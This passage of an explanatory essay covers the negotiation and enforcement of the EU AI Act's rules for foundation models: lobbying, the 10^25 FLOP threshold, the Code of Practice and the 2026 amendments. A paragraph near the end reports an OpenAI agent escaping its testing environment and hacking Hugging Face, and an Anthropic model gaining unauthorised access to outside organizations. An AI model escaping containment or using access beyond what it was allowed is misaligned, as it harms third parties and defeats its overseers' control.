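Reuters reported that the joint paper was likely to speed up the negotiations, but Parliament rejected it. Axel Voss, a German center-right member, wrote that "we cannot accept" the proposal on foundation models. He added that even minimum standards for self-regulation would need to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies, which Parliament was already asking for. Voss did not favor heavy regulation, and in the spring he had opposed classifying systems like ChatGPT as high-risk.

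On 27 November, Parliament's negotiators offered to accept a code of conduct if the law also contained some basic duties for all model makers and binding rules for models that posed systemic risks. They suggested criteria that the EU could update as the technology changed, and an exemption for models used in basic research. Spain replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, and the meeting ended without progress on the issue, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The governments' ambassadors were due to discuss a revised mandate for Spain on 1 December.

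| | Spain's tiered approach | Joint paper of 18 November | Parliament's offer of 27 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| All foundation models | Information on architecture, training and test results; respect for copyright opt-outs | A model card and a code of conduct | A code of conduct, plus technical information for companies that must comply with the Act |
| The most powerful models | Red-teaming before release and regular independent audits | Nothing extra | Binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation, testing and environmental impact |
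| Who checks | Independent auditors, for the most powerful models | An AI governance body could check the model cards | A future AI Office could examine the documents and evaluate the model |

Outside Parliament, critics mainly repeated the earlier objection that exempting model makers leaves the duties with their customers. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, raised it against the joint paper in *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future*, and so did Bareis. Europe had very few companies that trained foundation models and many that would build on them, so a rule that saved Mistral money might raise costs for far more European firms.

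Experts also wrote to the governments directly. In a letter of 26 November, the science and democracy group Atomium warned Macron, Scholz and Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, that companies regulating themselves might put profit before public safety. Two days later a group of AI experts told the German government that an Act weakened by leaving out foundation models would be a "historic failure". Control AI, a group that campaigns for strict rules, published a YouGov poll of 1,000 people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. More than 80 percent wanted the companies that create AI models to be legally liable for damage, though few respondents can have had a view on Article 28b.

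Meyer reported that Europe's creative industries supported regulating foundation models largely because they wanted the makers to reveal where their training data came from. The joint paper did not list this among its examples of what a model card might contain. The software industry opposed any new duties in this area, and on 27 November BSA and five other groups wrote to the negotiators that EU copyright law already provided a comprehensive framework. Mensch, too, later said that the Act should not force him to disclose business secrets.

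In an interview with Visser (2023) for Table.Media, published as *AI Act*, Daniel Privitera, who headed the Center for AI Risks and Impacts, proposed limiting strict rules to the strongest models. This offered a way to separate the start-ups' interests from those of the large American companies. He argued that letting developers in the United States write their own rules would harm Europe.

### Would a tiered rule have reached Mistral?

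The cost argument was strong in June, because Article 28b would have given a company with 22 employees the same duties as Google. The tiered approach mostly solved this problem. In December the negotiators set a training-compute threshold that only GPT-4, and perhaps Gemini and one or two other models, appeared to exceed, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). The article cited Mistral's latest model as an example of the trend toward smaller but more powerful models. The audits and other heavy duties would therefore not have applied to anything Mistral had released.

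The lighter duties would have applied to Mistral, but they overlapped heavily with the model card that France, Germany and Italy themselves wanted to make compulsory. Both would have required the company to describe its model and publish test results. The main differences were the copyright rules and that Spain's version would have been law. Neither difference looks like a threat to the company's existence.

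The three governments' own reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the claim that European companies could not afford to comply. Under an earlier proposal, the code of conduct would have bound only the major providers, most of them American. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reported that the governments objected because customers might then trust the smaller European providers less. That concern makes commercial sense, but it means the governments worried that an exemption would hurt European companies.

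The argument is more defensible when applied to future models and companies. Nobody knew in November where the threshold would be, and Mistral hoped to train larger models. O told the French inquiry in 2026 that the compute rule was no problem for a company that had raised as much money as Mistral, but that it was different for new ones. He argued that as training powerful models becomes easier, small firms will cross the threshold too, even if they use their models for something harmless. He wondered whether anyone could have founded Mistral after the Act. These concerns are a reason to raise the threshold over time, or to take the number of users into account, which O said he could accept, but they are a weak reason to have opposed any tier in 2023.

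VentureBeat's *The EU AI Act passed but Mistral parties on* reported that investors valued Mistral at about $2 billion in December 2023. By May 2026 it had 1,000 employees and a valuation of €12 billion. Mensch said in early 2024 that the final Act was "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis was also satisfied, crediting "a lot of work" for late improvements. Their success does not disprove O's warning, because the Act that passed was milder than the text he had attacked. Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) reported that well-financed AI start-ups in Germany and Britain had struggled or stopped making major models by January 2025. The Act's duties for model makers did not yet apply, so compliance costs can hardly have been the main cause.

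Mensch has since placed less weight on the Act. In March 2025 he called it premature and too focused on technology, but "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex, a regulatory news service. Four months later Mistral nonetheless joined Airbus and other companies in asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025).

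### The Microsoft partnership

In February 2024, less than three months after the deal on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. According to Time's *Mistral AI*, Microsoft would offer Mistral's models to its customers and give Mistral access to computing power in return. Microsoft also invested €15 million. The sum was small for both companies, but politicians had defended Mistral as Europe's answer to American dominance, and the partnership resembled Microsoft's much larger one with OpenAI.

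Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who had followed the negotiations closely, asked whether Microsoft and Mistral were already planning their partnership at the time. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's account of his reporting, many people involved had noticed Microsoft, Google and other large companies lobbying less toward the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front. The Commission separately said it would look into the partnership under competition law.

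Evidence on the timing came in June. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the talks had taken "some months of work", a period that overlapped with Mistral's campaign for looser rules. So Mistral was presenting itself to governments as an independent European alternative while it negotiated with one of the companies it was supposed to challenge, which ministers weighing the sovereignty argument would have wanted to know.

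But the overlap does not show that Mistral was lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. Mensch was already defending the same principle in public in early October, and it served his own business. The two companies also wanted different things that month. Microsoft told governments to cover the most capable models, while Mistral opposed regulating models at all. American firms had not left the lobbying entirely to Mistral, either. BSA, the lobby Microsoft founded, was still writing to negotiators in late November.

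"Trojan horses" includes no reply from Mistral to the accusation. Mensch answered it only indirectly in his 2026 testimony, when he said that he and his co-founders had seen an oligopoly forming among the large American companies and had created Mistral to counter it.

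## The December 2023 compromise and what became of it

Heikkilä assessed the deal in "Five things you need to know about the EU's new AI Act", her article of 11 December 2023. She wrote that the law brought in "important, binding rules on transparency and ethics", going beyond the voluntary promises that leading AI companies had made to the White House. On foundation models, however, she wrote that AI companies "still have a lot of wiggle room". She recalled that people were still talking about the metaverse when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. After ChatGPT, lawmakers felt they had to cover foundation models too.

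Much of the leeway came from negotiators' decision to base the strictest rules on the amount of computing used to train a model, which outsiders can usually only estimate. At a press conference that day, a Commission official declined to say whether any existing model qualified. "We will see what the companies will assess," the official said, according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply*.

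Heikkilä returned to this in the January 2024 outlook she wrote with her colleagues Tate Ryan-Mosley and Zeyi Yang. In the copy posted by the Boston Global Forum, they named GPT-4 and Google's Gemini as models that the EU believed could pose a "systemic" risk, but added that companies would assess for themselves whether their models were powerful enough to count.

Their forecasts were mostly good. They expected model makers to have one year to comply after the Act entered into force, and the duties did start to apply on 2 August 2025. They thought the first bans might apply by the end of 2024 "in the most optimistic scenario", but the bans took effect in February 2025. They also warned of steep fines, but the Commission could not fine a model maker until August 2026. They expected other companies to have two years to comply, but the EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

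### What model makers owe

The final law has two levels of duties. The provider of any GPAI model must:

- write technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand it and meet their own duties;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including authors' opt-outs from data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

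If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also:

- evaluate it, including by red-teaming;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

Makers of open-source models do not have to write the technical documentation or supply information to the companies that build on their models, unless the model poses systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

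This changes the position of the small firm with the CV-screening program. If it rents a closed model, the laboratory must give it documentation. If it downloads an open one, the maker may not have to give it anything beyond the public summary, although the firm can then test and retrain the model itself. The firm could also become the provider of a GPAI model if it retrains the model heavily. The Stack reported that the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original. A small firm that adjusts a large model with a few thousand CVs would use far less than that.

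### Working out the threshold

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual steps of arithmetic. The threshold is a total, so a slower computer can reach it by running for longer. In December 2023, the law firm Hogan Lovells mistakenly described it as a number of operations per second, which would measure speed.

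A common rule of thumb gives a rough answer from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about one-twelfth of the threshold. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the threshold. The amount of data matters as much as the number of parameters, so the smaller model would also reach the threshold if it were trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

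The maker can do the calculation in a minute, but an outsider often cannot, because companies may keep both numbers secret. This gave companies an advantage, though a smaller one than the phrase "self-assessment" suggests. The law firm Pinsent Masons explained that a company has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold, and can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite the computing used. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model is similarly capable or has a similar impact.

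### Who got what they wanted

Google had opposed this kind of rule. In a paper for EU governments that October, it said thresholds based on computing power, training data or the number of users were unsuitable (Google, 2023). It wanted a separate code of practice for the most advanced models. The table compares the main requests with the result.

| | Position in 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Duties for every foundation model, including work on foreseeable risks | Duties for every model, but risk work only for those with systemic risk |
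| France, Germany and Italy | A code of conduct and model cards, with no sanctions at first | Duties written into the law, with fines; a code that helps companies meet them |
| Mistral | No regulation of models as such | Regulation of models, with relief for most open-source ones |
| Google | No compute threshold; rules only for high-risk uses, plus a code | A compute threshold and duties for every model, plus a code |
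| Microsoft | Rules only for the most capable models | Extra rules for those, lighter ones for the rest |

Observers disagreed about who had won. Corporate Europe Observatory's view that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" implies a victory for the two start-ups and the governments that backed them. The law did suit them, since none of Mistral's models at the time faced the heavy duties and its open models qualified for the relief. But the three governments had asked for self-regulation and did not get it. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* describes the result as a graduated system, probably borrowed from the EU's law on online platforms, which also places the strictest duties on the largest companies.

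Others thought the technology industry as a whole had done well. Social Europe published a critique of the Act titled "deregulation in disguise". BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, complained that the deal left virtual assistants "basically unregulated", as Fortune (2023) reported. The Centre for Future Generations found "glaring loopholes" in the rules for the largest models and warned that the Act might become a "paper tiger". But one industry lobby quoted by Fortune predicted an "exodus" of European AI companies, while Jeannette Gorzala of the European AI Forum, which represents AI entrepreneurs, thought the provisions for smaller companies would strengthen European start-ups.

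Heikkilä's first takeaway supports a third reading, that lawmakers passed binding rules despite the lobbying. This reading fits the text of the law best. Google failed to get almost everything it asked for, and the companies' joint resistance to publishing information about training material also failed. The final deal looks much like the tiered approach that Spain was negotiating in October, before France, Germany and Italy opposed it. One difference is that Spain's plan included regular independent audits of the most powerful models, while the Act lets their makers run the evaluations themselves. This is a real concession, but the published record does not show which company or government obtained it.

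The compromise is narrower than Parliament's text, because most of the risk duties in Article 28b now apply only to models with systemic risk. But Spain's plan had already confined the heavy duties to the most powerful models, so the November campaign cannot explain this change by itself.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties briefly, so a company could reasonably ask what counts as an adequate evaluation or a sufficiently detailed policy. The Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to answer such questions. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk.

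By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha had signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Mistral signed in the same summer that it asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years, so its signature is little evidence that it supported the law.

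The code resembles what France, Germany and Italy had proposed, but they wanted codes of conduct to replace legal duties. A company that refuses to sign the code must still meet all its obligations under the Act and show in some other way that it complies. Signing makes compliance easier to show but does not establish it. Marcelin (2026) points out in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a European Parliament research service briefing, that only a harmonised standard, an official technical standard recognised by the EU, can create a legal presumption of compliance.

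In December 2023, Hogan Lovells expected codes to be an interim measure until such standards existed. Marcelin reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to start developing any for GPAI models. The codes will probably remain in use for years.

Mensch opposed any regulation of models in 2023, but Mistral has continued to make voluntary promises about safety. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the company joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in November 2026 in signing President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked enforcement power.

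In 2024, Aleph Alpha shifted from competing over large general-purpose models to making software that helps companies and public authorities use AI. By then, it had less at stake in the rules for model makers than in November 2023.

### The first uses of the new powers

Model makers have had legal duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, does most of this work.

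The AI Office began by sending formal requests for information to providers of GPAI models on 24 August, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler (2026), a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, and more than 30 companies had received them, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some letters concerned the safety of the most advanced models, while others concerned copyright and transparency and went especially to companies that had stayed out of the AI Office's voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training content.

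These letters already reduce the wiggle room that Heikkilä described. A company still does the first calculation, but it now has to defend the result to an authority that can demand documents and fine it if they are misleading.

That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models, and an Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organizations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to an October Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had told reporters on 11 September that providers should "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw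 or recall a model, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts testing before a model's release, as the New York Times noted in an analysis summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The incidents also expose a weakness in the 2023 argument that the law should regulate uses. No hospital, employer or other customer had chosen a risky use for the OpenAI agent, so there was no customer to hold responsible. Only the laboratory could have prevented the break-in. But a law that places duties on the laboratory may also fail to address the danger if most of those duties begin when the model goes on sale.

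Two people who took part in the 2023 talks for Parliament were dissatisfied with the Commission's response. According to Gao (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Voss said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

Staffing may explain part of this. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating models had 36 people in late July. That is about one person for each company that received a letter. So far, the known enforcement against model makers has consisted of questions, and it is too early to tell whether fines or restrictions will follow.

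### Is 10^25 out of date?

In a recital, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the negotiators called the figure an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplemented with tests of what models can do. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation.

Models passed the threshold sooner than many had expected. Few exceeded it at the time of the deal, but by February 2025 the research institute Epoch AI had counted several more, including Mistral's Large 2, according to LexisNexis (2025). Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, about seven months after the deal had spared all its existing models the heavy duties.

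In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported for MLex that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. In the United States, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has since criticized a proposed safety rule that used the same figure. He put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, and warned that such a low cutoff would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

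This is a good argument for a higher threshold, but raising it would worsen another problem, which is that capable models can fall below it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and very capable model in early 2025, Regnier told Pinsent Masons that it had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". One way to do this is to use only part of the model for each token. If a model with 400 billion parameters uses 40 billion of them at a time, the rule of thumb gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP for 15 trillion tokens, a tenth of the earlier figure and well below the threshold, although the model may be nearly as capable.

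So the current threshold includes models that are no longer exceptional and can miss some that are. Raising it helps only with the first group. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, then evaluating them before deciding on safety measures. The Act partly works this way, because a company can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. But both routes require staff who can judge a model's abilities, and the AI Office has few of them.

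### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, after companies and some governments had asked for delays. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards bodies had missed their deadlines. The rules for sensitive uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Providers of generative systems already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to mark their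 output in a way that machines can detect.

The amendments did not roll back any duties already in force, including the core duties for GPAI models, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on the information site euaiact.com. They also kept the 10^25 threshold. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU had gained time without fixing what she sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems.

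Because of the delay, the small firm with the CV-screening program has no duties as the provider of a high-risk system until December 2027. But a laboratory that has released a new model since August 2025 already owes the firm documentation, and the Commission can fine the laboratory for not providing it. For the 28 months between those dates, the law does nearly the opposite of what Google and Microsoft had asked for, which was to regulate the hiring tool and leave the model alone.
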